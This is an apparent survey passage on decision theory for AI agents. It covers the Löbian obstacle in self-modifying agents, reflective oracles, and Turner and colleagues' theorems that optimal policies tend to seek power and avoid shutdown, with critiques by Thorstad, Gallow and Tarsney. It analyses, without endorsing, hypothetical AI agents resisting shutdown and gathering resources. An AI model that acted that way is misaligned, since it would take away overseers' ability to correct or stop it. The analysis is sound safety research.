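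Suppose every agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC cannot prove itself sound, so the fourth step of the argument fails and the agent presses the button at once. But for the same reason, the agent cannot justify replacing itself with a slightly improved copy that also relies on ZFC, even when the change is obviously safe. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, named after a theorem of Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares are interested in AI systems that rewrite their own programs, which would need to avoid both the obstacle and the paradox.

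One compromise is a finite chain of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ add the assumption that T₀ is sound, let T₂ add the assumption that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to a successor with T₆, which can hand over to one with T₅, and so on, for seven handovers in total. The agent with T₀ can't justify another, so it presses the button. But this also limits the agent to seven improvements to itself that rely on this kind of trust.

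Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs an endless chain of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. The nth theory is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that the next theory is consistent unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each theory can prove that its own n encodes no such proof, and therefore that the next theory is consistent. It can't prove this for all n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

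Trusting a successor's consistency is enough for a goal such as "never destroy the world". If the successor's theory proved that a plan would never destroy the world, and the plan did so at step 500, the theory could also verify what happened at step 500 and would contradict itself. But no finite number of steps without a press can refute "someone will eventually press the button", so a consistent theory might prove this statement even if it is false. The agents therefore cannot use their trust in one another to put off the press forever. Since all the theories in this chain are sound, they can't all prove that a later agent will press, and at least one agent does press.

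*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a workshop on the subject, includes a "consistency waterfall" of this kind among the constructions that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. The construction is still awkward because the agent has to rewrite itself at every step to remain trustworthy by its earlier standards.

### Reflective oracles

The paradox can remain even when probabilities replace proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that it arises in almost the same form in a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle. A simpler probabilistic version of the paradox uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle.

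Each question to the oracle consists of a program and a number p. Under the definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), if the program is sure to finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle answers "yes" when the probability of a 1 is above p and "no" when it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's randomness prevents contradictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "liar" program that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always giving the same answer would make the oracle wrong, so it must give each answer half the time.

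*Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses the device to model agents whose surroundings contain other agents like themselves. Such an agent can query the oracle to find its best act, because if it simulated the others while they simulated it, the simulations would never end.

Suppose each agent at the button consults a reflective oracle. Let vᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or some later agent presses. Agent i must press if vᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or not if vᵢ₊₁ equals 1.

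Every vᵢ must equal 1. If some vᵢ were below 1, vᵢ₊₁ would be too, because any press at step i + 1 or later is also a press at step i or later. Agent i would then have to press, which would make vᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. But since every vᵢ equals 1, every agent is free to do nothing, and the oracle can meet its definition even if nobody ever presses.

The oracle can do this because nothing connects its probabilities to an actual press. If agent i waits, the definition requires only that vᵢ = vᵢ₊₁. If all the agents wait, a value of 1 at every step satisfies this requirement, as does the correct value, 0.

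### A recursion with no base case

A natural objection is that the agents' reasoning was never valid, because it is a recursion without a base case. Each claim that someone will press rests on the next agent's claim, and no claim rests on a press. The formal version by Fallenstein and Soares has the same gap. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next agent's choice is worth. If every agent waits, each agent's value of waiting equals the next agent's, and nothing determines what that value is.

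Any last step supplies a base case. Suppose nobody can press the button after step 100. Agent 100 has no later agent to rely on and must press if nobody has done so already. Earlier agents can wait, because their belief that someone will press is now true.

The agents don't need a fixed deadline as long as the order of successors is *well-founded*, meaning that no line of handovers can continue forever. For example, the first agent could choose any whole number and pass it on, with each successor reducing it by one and pressing when it reaches zero. The finite chain from T₇ to T₀ works the same way. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* asks for a similar guarantee about reasoning in general, that for every decision, some particular version of the agent should have checked the matter itself.

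The objection identifies the mistake, but a base case guarantees only that some agent will eventually press the button. Agents that don't care about timing may still leave it to the last step. A base case also fixes a limit in advance, whereas the designers of the endless chains wanted an agent that could keep improving itself without one.

Some readers doubt that the endless case matters, since no real agent will have infinitely many steps. Defenders reply that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, even if time never ends. If a formal model of good reasoning misses this, it leaves out part of how people reason, and that omission may matter in finite problems too.

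### Making late acts count for less

Another repair changes the agent's goal so that very late acts can change its utility only slightly. The original goal doesn't meet this condition, because the first press raises utility from 0 to 1 no matter how late it comes.

Fallenstein and Soares use discounting for this purpose. If the weights on all future steps have a finite sum, the steps after some late date can contribute very little. The claim that one plan is at least as good as another then becomes a claim about every finite horizon, which a computer could check for each horizon. This claim has the same form as "never destroy the world", so agents can trust their successors' proofs of it within an endless chain of sound theories. In the button example, with a discount factor of 0.99, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99.

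The repair is harder to accept for other goals. If late events hardly matter, there must be some number of years after which a flourishing civilisation could end with almost no loss compared with lasting forever.

### Fred's game

In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues describe a game in which Fred wins a prize only if he says "1" infinitely often, and he says "0" every time. He resembles the agents at the button, but he needn't have any false belief about the future. An agent at the button would press immediately if it correctly foresaw that nobody else would. But Fred could correctly foresee that all his later answers will be "0" and still have no reason to say "1" now, because a single "1" would not win the prize.

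The repairs for the button therefore don't help Fred. He has no terminal action, since no single answer completes the task, and he could never win if the game had a last round. Making late answers count for less would change his goal because, for any date, the prize depends only on the answers he gives after it.

Fred needs something that influences infinitely many answers together, such as an intention to say "1" every time. Arntzenius and colleagues fault him only if he could have formed such an intention and didn't. They think he has made no irrational decision if he couldn't form one, or if he formed one and had the bad luck to say "0" every time anyway.

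Unreliability could also save him. The rare, independent slips that would get Eve expelled from the Garden would make Fred certain to win.

### Successors that might fail

An agent that weighs probabilities can trust its successor a great deal without trusting it completely. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study such agents, which maximise expected utility, in *Understanding Trust*. They cite Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

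Suppose each time such an agent waits, there is a 1% chance that its successor breaks down and nobody ever presses the button. This has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent should press now. Even a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, because without any risk, pressing now and waiting are exactly tied.

The model in Fallenstein and Soares allows for this doubt by including a probability that the agent will no longer be working as designed at the next step. Their agent has a default act, here pressing the button, and departs from it only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Their argument justifies a handover only if a successor taking its own default act would do at least as well as the agent would by taking its default now. With a 1% chance of a breakdown that leaves the button unpressed, the successor's default is worth 0.99 and the agent's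 own is worth 1, so the argument fails. The paradox arises in their example because the chance of a breakdown is zero.

The doubt also supplies the missing base case for an agent that wants only a good enough chance of a press. If agent i waits, its estimate must now satisfy vᵢ = 0.99vᵢ₊₁. The estimates therefore have to rise by about 1% with each agent that waits, which can't go on for long because no probability exceeds 1. An agent that requires at least a 95% chance can put off the press by at most five steps, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951 and 0.99⁶ is about 0.941.

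The chance that a successor won't press breaks the tie between pressing now and waiting only if that failure would destroy the opportunity. If the successor might only miss its turn, and the next one can still press, waiting carries no penalty and the tie remains. A small doubt about the successor also can't outweigh a larger gain from waiting, as with the fund whose growth more than offsets its risks.

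## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The agent at the button can get what it wants with a single act, but most goals take many. Some things help with nearly all of these goals, such as staying in existence, having money and being free to move. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that highly capable AI agents would therefore tend to pursue these things whatever their final goals, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. If they are right, one might expect such an agent to keep gathering power and options without end.

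In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a formal version of part of this idea for Markov decision processes. Their theorems show that, in one sense, most goals favour keeping options open, but they do not imply that an agent will keep them open forever.

### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a small environment. The agent first chooses to enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down, and the choice is permanent. The right room has two places, R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. In the left room it can stay at L1, but if it moves to L2 it must return to L1 at the next step.

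A policy's *visit distribution* gives the total discounted number of visits it makes to each state. With γ = 0.5, an agent that starts at L1 and stays there makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 visits to L1. If it instead alternates between L1 and L2, it makes 4/3 visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state times the reward there. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything an agent could do from there, whatever its reward function.

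The POWER of a state s is how well an agent could do from s, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn at random, R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of that state under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect the reward of its current state. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

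Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number, evenly spread between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. At R1, the agent can settle in the better of two states. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3. At L1, an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step. The POWER of L1 is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.58 at γ = 0.99.

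When γ is close to 1, an agent can lose a lot of POWER in a single step only if it can't quickly go back. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, moving between R1 and R2 can change POWER by at most 0.01.

### Counting reward functions

These figures depend on the distribution from which the rewards are drawn. If only the shutdown state ever brought a reward, it would have more POWER than any state in either room. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

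The options at one state *contain a copy* of the options at another if swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from the second state into one available from the first. For example, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns staying at L1 into staying at R1, and alternating between L1 and L2 into alternating between R1 and R2. An agent at R1 can do both, and it can also move to R2 and stay there, so the options at R1 contain a copy of those at L1, plus one more.

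If a reward function makes L1 a better place to be than R1, such as one that gives 1 at L1 and L2 and 0 everywhere else, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces a reward function that makes R1 better. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many permutations of any set of rewards favour R1 as favour L1. Turner and colleagues prove the same for POWER. For any distribution of rewards, at least as many of its permutations give R1 more POWER than L1 as give L1 more POWER than R1, which is what "most" means in their theorems.

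Another theorem compares two actions. Suppose the visit distributions that follow the first contain a copy of those that follow the second, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of the two actions now. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations as the second. Going right therefore tends to be better than going left at every discount factor.

The result about shutdown applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up. If there are at least three states in which it could stay forever, it will tend not to end up in any particular one of them. Shutdown is one of these states, and the agent can't get from there to the others, so it tends to avoid shutting down. In Pac-Man, for example, dying right away leads to one final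 screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

With independent, evenly spread rewards, an agent of this kind in the two-room environment should go right for 47% of reward functions, go left for 29% and shut down for 24%. Going right is the best choice more often than either alternative, but not for a majority of reward functions. The theorems compare options two at a time, so their "most" doesn't mean an observer should expect the agent to go right.

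An action that leads to more POWER can even be less likely to be optimal. The following case has the same figures as a counterexample by Turner and colleagues. A walker can go straight to a fork, from which paths lead to two villages, or go first to a lodge. From the lodge, the walker can stay for good or continue to the fork. At γ = 1 the lodge has a POWER of 3/4 because it leaves three final destinations open, while the fork leaves two and has a POWER of 2/3. But going to the lodge is best only if the walker prefers it to both villages, which is true of one reward function in three. Otherwise, stopping at the lodge only delays the walker's arrival at the preferred village.

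### Agents that do not act optimally

Real agents seldom follow optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the results to any *retargetable* decision procedure, meaning one where permuting the settings can switch it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by meeting a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four. In general, if each setting that leads to one kind of outcome has n permutations that lead to another kind, and no two of those settings share a permutation, at least n times as many settings lead to the second kind.

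The result doesn't cover a program that chooses death whatever its settings, or a learning algorithm too weak to find the alternatives. One such algorithm, DQN, doesn't learn to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, however the rewards are divided among the items to collect. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget, and so to show power-seeking tendencies more strongly.

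An agent can also gain power by learning, without moving. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for agents that can find only some of the policies open to them. Suppose an agent could end up in any of five places but knows how to reach only three. If each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best of those three has an expected reward of 3/4. Once the agent learns how to reach the other two, the expected reward of its best option rises to 5/6.

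### Whose uncertainty?

The random reward function in the theorems can describe an observer's uncertainty about what an agent wants. The formula for POWER finds the best policy for each reward function separately and then takes the average, so it describes agents that already know what they want.

An agent that didn't know its reward function, and would never learn anything about it, would have to choose one policy for all of them. With independent, evenly spread rewards, every final state would then be worth 1/2 to it, and having two or two hundred to choose from would be worth no more. For two final states, the difference between knowing and not knowing is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. This is the quasi-option value from the example of the wild land, with the agent's own reward function in place of the unknown benefits. Extra options help only an agent that knows something about what it wants or expects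 to find out. (How an agent behaves when it is uncertain of its own objective is a separate problem.)

An agent that knows its reward function keeps its options open only when that leads to what it wants. A game in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* shows why an observer might mistake this for a preference for waiting. Each day, the agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are 100 prizes and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of them. On the first day, an observer who doesn't know its favourite should be 99% confident that it will wait. But the agent takes its favourite when it comes up, on average after about 50 days. If it reaches day 99 without taking a prize, the observer should give only even odds that it will wait again.

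The same is true if the agent can keep all its options open by staying where it is. Imagine a hall with nine exits, each leading to a different place that the agent can never leave. If rewards are independent and γ is close to 1, then for 90% of reward functions the agent should leave at once. For the other 10%, it should stay because the hall itself is the best place to be, not to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues similarly note that a robot that cares only about average reward tends not to stay in the centre of a room, even if it could idle there.

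The theorems also exclude cases where there is no best time to act. They cover environments with finitely many states, where every reward function has an optimal policy. Modeling a button whose reward rises forever, or a fund that never stops growing, requires infinitely many states.

### How many options are enough?

An agent may have to acquire options before it knows how useful each one will be. Suppose each option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, and the agent learns what its options are worth only after it stops acquiring them. If their values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of k options is worth k/(k + 1) on average. One more option adds 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) to that average. The ninth option adds about 0.011 and the tenth adds about 0.009, so the agent should stop at nine.

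The agent stops so soon partly because no option can be worth more than 1. If the values instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, they would have no upper limit, though high values would be rare. The kth option would then add 1/k on average. The agent should stop at 99 options, since the hundredth would add an average of 1/100, exactly what the agent gives up to get it.

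| Options held | Best option, values from 0 to 1 | Gain from one more | Best option, exponential values | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 1.50 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.024 | 2.28 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 2.83 | 0.100 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 5.18 | 0.010 |

Very large values can be more common still. If the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/(4x²) for every x above ½, the average value is again 1, but the agent should acquire nearly 2,000 options. Even so, the gain from one more option falls towards zero whenever the average value of an option is finite. Any fixed cost per option, however small, therefore eventually exceeds the gain, and the agent should stop acquiring options.

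Discounting also gives the agent a reason to stop accumulating options. If options are free but each takes one step to acquire, then at γ = 0.99 the agent should stop at nine or ten options if their values are evenly spread, and at 25 if their values are exponentially distributed. Without discounting, every new free option is worth having, so there is no best number to stop at, as with the free reports on projects A and B.

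A growing fund is different because growth multiplies the reward from whatever the agent eventually does. At 5% growth, each step adds more than the step before. Another option only improves the agent's chance of having a very good one, and it improves that chance less when the agent already has many. Turner and colleagues also prove that the POWER of a state can't exceed the average value of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. An argument for endless accumulation therefore has to rely on growth in what the agent can achieve, not just on the usefulness of having more options.

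### Do the theorems predict dangerous agents?

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support fears that AI agents will disempower humanity. To justify those fears, one would have to show that many agents are likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree, not just that power would help them. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because most also care about other people and the law.

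One of Thorstad's objections, *premise shifting*, is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an agent is already pursuing something dangerous. They would explain why such an agent is hard to stop, but not why it would be dangerous. The step from keeping options open to taking resources from others remains a conjecture.

The theorem about shutdown doesn't assume a dangerous goal. It applies equally to an agent that wants to make tea, and if such an agent resists being switched off, that is a problem in itself. But the theorem doesn't establish how much the agent would sacrifice to stay on. In the two-room environment, avoiding shutdown harms nobody, and an agent that prefers to keep running there might still accept shutdown if the only alternative were to hurt someone.

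Thorstad's *Dreamland* problem concerns how the theorems count states. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so most reward functions favour going there. With 20 dream states and independent, evenly spread rewards, an agent that cares about average reward should choose Dreamland for 87% of reward functions, compared with only 24% for the original shutdown state.

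If this conclusion is right, there is an easy way to make agents harmless. Anyone who rejects it will probably say that a sensible agent would see no important difference between one dream state and another. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

The best reply is to count states separately only if the agent's goals might plausibly distinguish between them. Few goals depend on which sheep the agent is counting, while many depend on what happens in the outside world. This restores the case for avoiding shutdown, but only by assuming something about which goals agents are likely to have. Predictions about waiting also depend on how states are counted. If the hall with nine exits were described as a thousand slightly different spots, each with its own independent reward, staying in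 the hall would be best for 99% of reward functions.

Thorstad also objects that permutations are *motivationally inert*, meaning that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one.

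Turner and colleagues accept that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems can help estimate what happens when designers fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training goes wrong and gives the agent a random permutation of the intended rewards, and that 90% of permutations favour avoiding shutdown. The chance of getting an agent that avoids shutdown for this reason is then 4.5%. The theorems help justify the 90%, but the 5% and the assumption that failures are random have to come from evidence about training. Turner and Tadepalli's extension has the same limitation, because designers don't choose training settings at random either.

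### More choices and more power

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a rational agent's desires are random, and asks what the agent would be likely to do. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In a sequence of choices, it tends to preserve its present desires and to favour acts that allow more choices later, as in the game with the prizes.

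Gallow argues that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival or power. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because only one plan starts with the safe option and all the others start with roulette. An agent can also be more likely to make one choice than another without being likely to make either. Asked for a number between one and a billion, people are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either.

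The single-choice results are weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because resources are useful mainly for later choices and these results cover only one choice. The roulette example depends on the unusual rule that playing safe ends the game. If the agent could play safe and still have all its later choices, the same bias would favour safety. Still, Gallow has shown that one can't predict whether an agent will try to survive or gather resources without knowing which choices doing so would make possible and what the agent would have to give up.

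*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. The agent's utilities are random, and Tarsney assumes little about them except that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

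If a position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position also lets the agent improve slightly on any of the old lotteries, whatever its preferences, the agent is certain to choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent has only one lottery, which it could usually have got by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information also fits the model, for the same reason that Good's theorem holds.

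Gallow objects that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent able to widen its range of lotteries in every direction will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

Few real choices are this clear, since most acts open some possibilities and close others. We can compare such acts by relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with states, but the results are weaker. Suppose one branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose either probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the first branch, the second branch offers the same probabilities and one more option. But the agent will take the second branch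 only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is no more likely than the reverse.

Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict what agents with random utilities will choose. In his example, an agent faces four possible outcomes and chooses between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one is certain to get an outcome it wants from the first position, but has a 5/6 chance from the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it from the first position and a 1/2 chance from the second. To predict the choice, an observer needs to know which kind of agent is more common.

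The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an AI agent will do when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than when many others also hold power. In the second case, seeking power is usually risky and means giving up other things.

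Even an agent that sought absolute power would have reason to stop once it could bring about any outcome, because more power would add nothing. In this model, it would then have no reason to wait if it knew which outcome it wanted, though it might still wait if it did not know what it ought to want.

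## Agents that do not know their own objective

An agent has *objective uncertainty* when it is unsure which reward function it ought to serve. If it expects to find out, it has a reason to gather options and resources before it has any use for them. An agent that will never know what it wants gains nothing from having more options.

Such agents are of practical interest to AI designers, who often specify an objective badly and correct it later. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes specification as a repeated game in which the designers choose a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it once they see the result. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before the correction, a better reward function can't undo the damage.

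### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this situation as a game between a human and an AI assistant. Both can see the state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant has a probability distribution over the possible ones. At some random step the human announces the true function in full. Until then the assistant has no way of learning more about it, and nothing it does affects when the announcement comes. (An agent that can hasten or prevent the announcement raises further problems.)

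People often face similar problems. A ride-hailing driver with no passenger yet can wait near many likely customers. A restaurant can prepare ingredients that suit many possible orders before anyone sits down.

After the announcement, the assistant simply follows the best policy for the true reward function, so the only difficulty is what to do before it. Let R̄(s) be the reward in state s, averaged over all the reward functions that the assistant considers possible. If the announcement comes at step t, a policy is worth

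(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ, γ)]

per step, where E averages over the time of the announcement and the states that the assistant visits.

To prove this, Turner and colleagues split the assistant's future at step t. Before the announcement, the assistant can't match its behaviour to the true reward function, so it can expect only the average reward of each state it visits. Afterwards it gets the optimal value of sₜ under the true function. Averaged over the possible functions, this value is the POWER of sₜ plus the reward in sₜ, which the average-reward term already includes. An assistant that does well therefore collects high average reward while staying in states from which it could pursue many objectives.

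The calculation becomes simpler if the human has the same chance p of making the announcement at each step. This is the *revelation probability*. Before the announcement, the assistant should then behave as if it had a known reward function,

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄*(s),

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here V̄*(s) is the optimal value of state s, averaged over the possible reward functions. The discount factor is lower than γ because each step may be the last before the announcement. Decision problems with hidden information are generally very hard to compute, but this formula turns the assistant's problem into an ordinary MDP.

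Now suppose the agent holding the fund does not know whether project A or project B serves its objective. Holding the fund brings no reward. But if the agent learned its objective while holding it, it could get a reward of 1 at the next step, so V̄* is γ and R′ is pγ. With p = 2% and γ = 0.99, R′ is 0.0198 and the new discount factor is 0.9702. Holding the fund until the announcement is then worth 0.0198/(1 − 0.9702), or about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for spending it today. The agent behaves as if the unspent fund paid it a small income, although it wants the money only for what it may later do with it.

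### When only options matter, and when they don't

If every state has the same average reward, nothing the assistant does before the announcement changes the first term of the formula, so only POWER matters. In the hall with nine exits, a patient agent that knows its reward function should usually leave at once. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that doesn't know its reward function expects 1/2 per step whether it stays or leaves. It should stay, because after an announcement it could choose the best of ten places, which is worth 10/11 on average.

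This agent stays in the hall as long as there is any chance of an announcement, however small. If none ever comes, it stays forever, but on average it does no worse than if it had left, because it receives as much reward while it waits as it could expect anywhere else.

POWER is also all that matters to an assistant that cares only about its long-run average reward, even if some states look better than others, because the steps before the announcement don't affect an average over infinite time.

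If every state has the same POWER, the assistant should instead collect as much average reward as it can before the announcement. The same is true for any assistant that discounts future reward as the expected time to the announcement grows without limit, because the POWER term disappears. So if the holder of the fund never expects to learn its objective, it should spend the money at once, even though it has only an even chance of choosing the right project.

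Stuart Armstrong's *resource gathering and precorriged agents* describes an agent that cares only about its options. Let u be a utility function proportional to the number of paperclips. The agent's utility is u if some future observation X turns out one way and −u if it turns out the other. Both results are equally likely, and the agent can't influence which one occurs. X might be an observation of a distant galaxy.

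Until the agent observes X, making a paperclip is as likely to be bad as good, so the agent has no preference about how many there are. But it starts gathering resources now because it will need them whether it ends up making or destroying paperclips. In the delayed specification game, the average reward would be zero in every state, leaving only POWER.

This agent still has a special interest in paperclips. Armstrong points out that it would try desperately to head a committee that sets the world's number of paperclips, but would care much less about heading a similar committee for staples. Armstrong describes a purer resource gatherer by using a distribution over many utility functions in which each function is exactly as likely as its opposite.

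Armstrong also suggests adding some of this motivation to an agent that has an objective now but will get a different one later. Suppose an agent maximises u today, and everyone knows it will switch to another objective tomorrow. If it acts like an agent that will always maximise u, it will hand over £1,000,000 to anyone who promises to return three times as much tomorrow if it still maximises u. It would be harder to exploit if it also gave some weight, C, to being able to serve its possible later objectives.

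C has a role similar to p's in R′, except that Armstrong gives each possible later objective and its opposite equal weight, to keep the agent focused on u for now. The agent therefore prepares for both, even if it knows which one it will get.

### How likely must an announcement be?

The fund lies between these extremes because it earns nothing until the agent spends it, so waiting has a price. Let W be the value of waiting for the announcement. At the next step, the agent learns its objective with probability p and gets 1. Otherwise it is back where it started. So

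W = γ(p + (1 − p)W), which gives W = γp/(1 − γ + γp).

Waiting is worth more than 0.5 when p is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, or about 1.01% at γ = 0.99. If p is 0.5%, waiting is worth 0.33, so the agent should spend the fund today. If p is 2%, it should wait, which will take 50 steps on average.

If the probability p of an announcement is the same in every period, an agent that should wait today should keep waiting until the announcement comes. If p is also positive, the announcement eventually comes with probability 1, so the agent doesn't defer indefinitely. But p may not be constant and positive, because the human might have lost interest or might never have intended to say anything.

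Turner and colleagues recommend a constant p when the agent knows only how long an announcement takes on average, because this assumes as little as possible beyond the average. If that average is 50 steps, the agent sets p to 1/50 and learns nothing from a long silence. An agent that is unsure of p should lower its estimate of p as the silence continues.

Suppose the agent's uncertainty about p has a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has an average of 10% and gives more weight to lower values. After n steps without an announcement, its estimate of p is 1/(10 + n). The threshold at γ = 0.99 is 1/99, which the estimate reaches after 89 such steps. The agent should then stop waiting and spend the fund on either project. It has a 9% chance of getting that far without learning its objective.

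The agent only needs to look one step ahead to decide when to give up. Further silence would lower its estimate again, so if waiting one more step isn't worthwhile, waiting longer won't be either.

An agent that already has some idea of its objective should stop waiting sooner. If b is the expected utility of spending the fund without an announcement, the threshold is (1 − γ)b/(γ(1 − b)). The table shows how this threshold rises with b at γ = 0.99, and how long an agent with the Beta(1, 9) distribution should wait.

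| Confidence in the better-looking project (b) | Lowest p that justifies waiting | Silent steps before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 89 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 56 |
| 75% | 3.0% | 23 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 1 |
| 99% | 100% | 0 |

An agent that is 99% confident gains nothing by waiting, even if the announcement is certain to come tomorrow. But Armstrong's agent gets a value of 0 from acting before it observes X, so any chance of learning X justifies waiting. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern of delays in their travelling agents, under very different models of movement and observation.

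The form of the agent's doubt about p also matters. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that no announcement will ever come, and that otherwise p is 10%. Its initial estimate of p is 9%, close to the 10% in the previous example. But silence now counts more strongly against an announcement, and an agent with b = 50% should give up after 42 steps instead of 89. If an announcement is coming, the agent has about a 1% chance of missing it by stopping then.

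If this agent doesn't discount, it never reaches a point at which it should give up. A plan to give up after n silent steps is worth 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ, which rises with n. But waiting forever is worth only 0.9, because there is a 10% chance that the agent never spends the fund. No plan is best, as with the button whose reward rises towards 1, and an agent that always waits one more step does worse than one that gives up after 21 silent steps.

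### If the fund is also growing

If the fund grows while the agent waits, or the agent may lose it, the growth factor m replaces γ in the threshold. With no growth, a 2% hazard and γ = 0.99, m is about 0.97 and the agent should wait only if p is above 3.1%. With 5% growth, a 2% hazard and γ = 0.97, m is just under 1 and the threshold falls to about 0.19%. The agent should then wait even for an announcement that takes 500 steps on average, although it will probably lose the fund long before then.

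The agent should spend the fund as soon as it learns its objective if m is below 1, but should keep waiting if m is above 1. With the same growth and hazard but γ = 0.99, m is about 1.02. An announcement doubles the expected utility of spending, whether today or at any later step, so each step of waiting still adds 1.9%.

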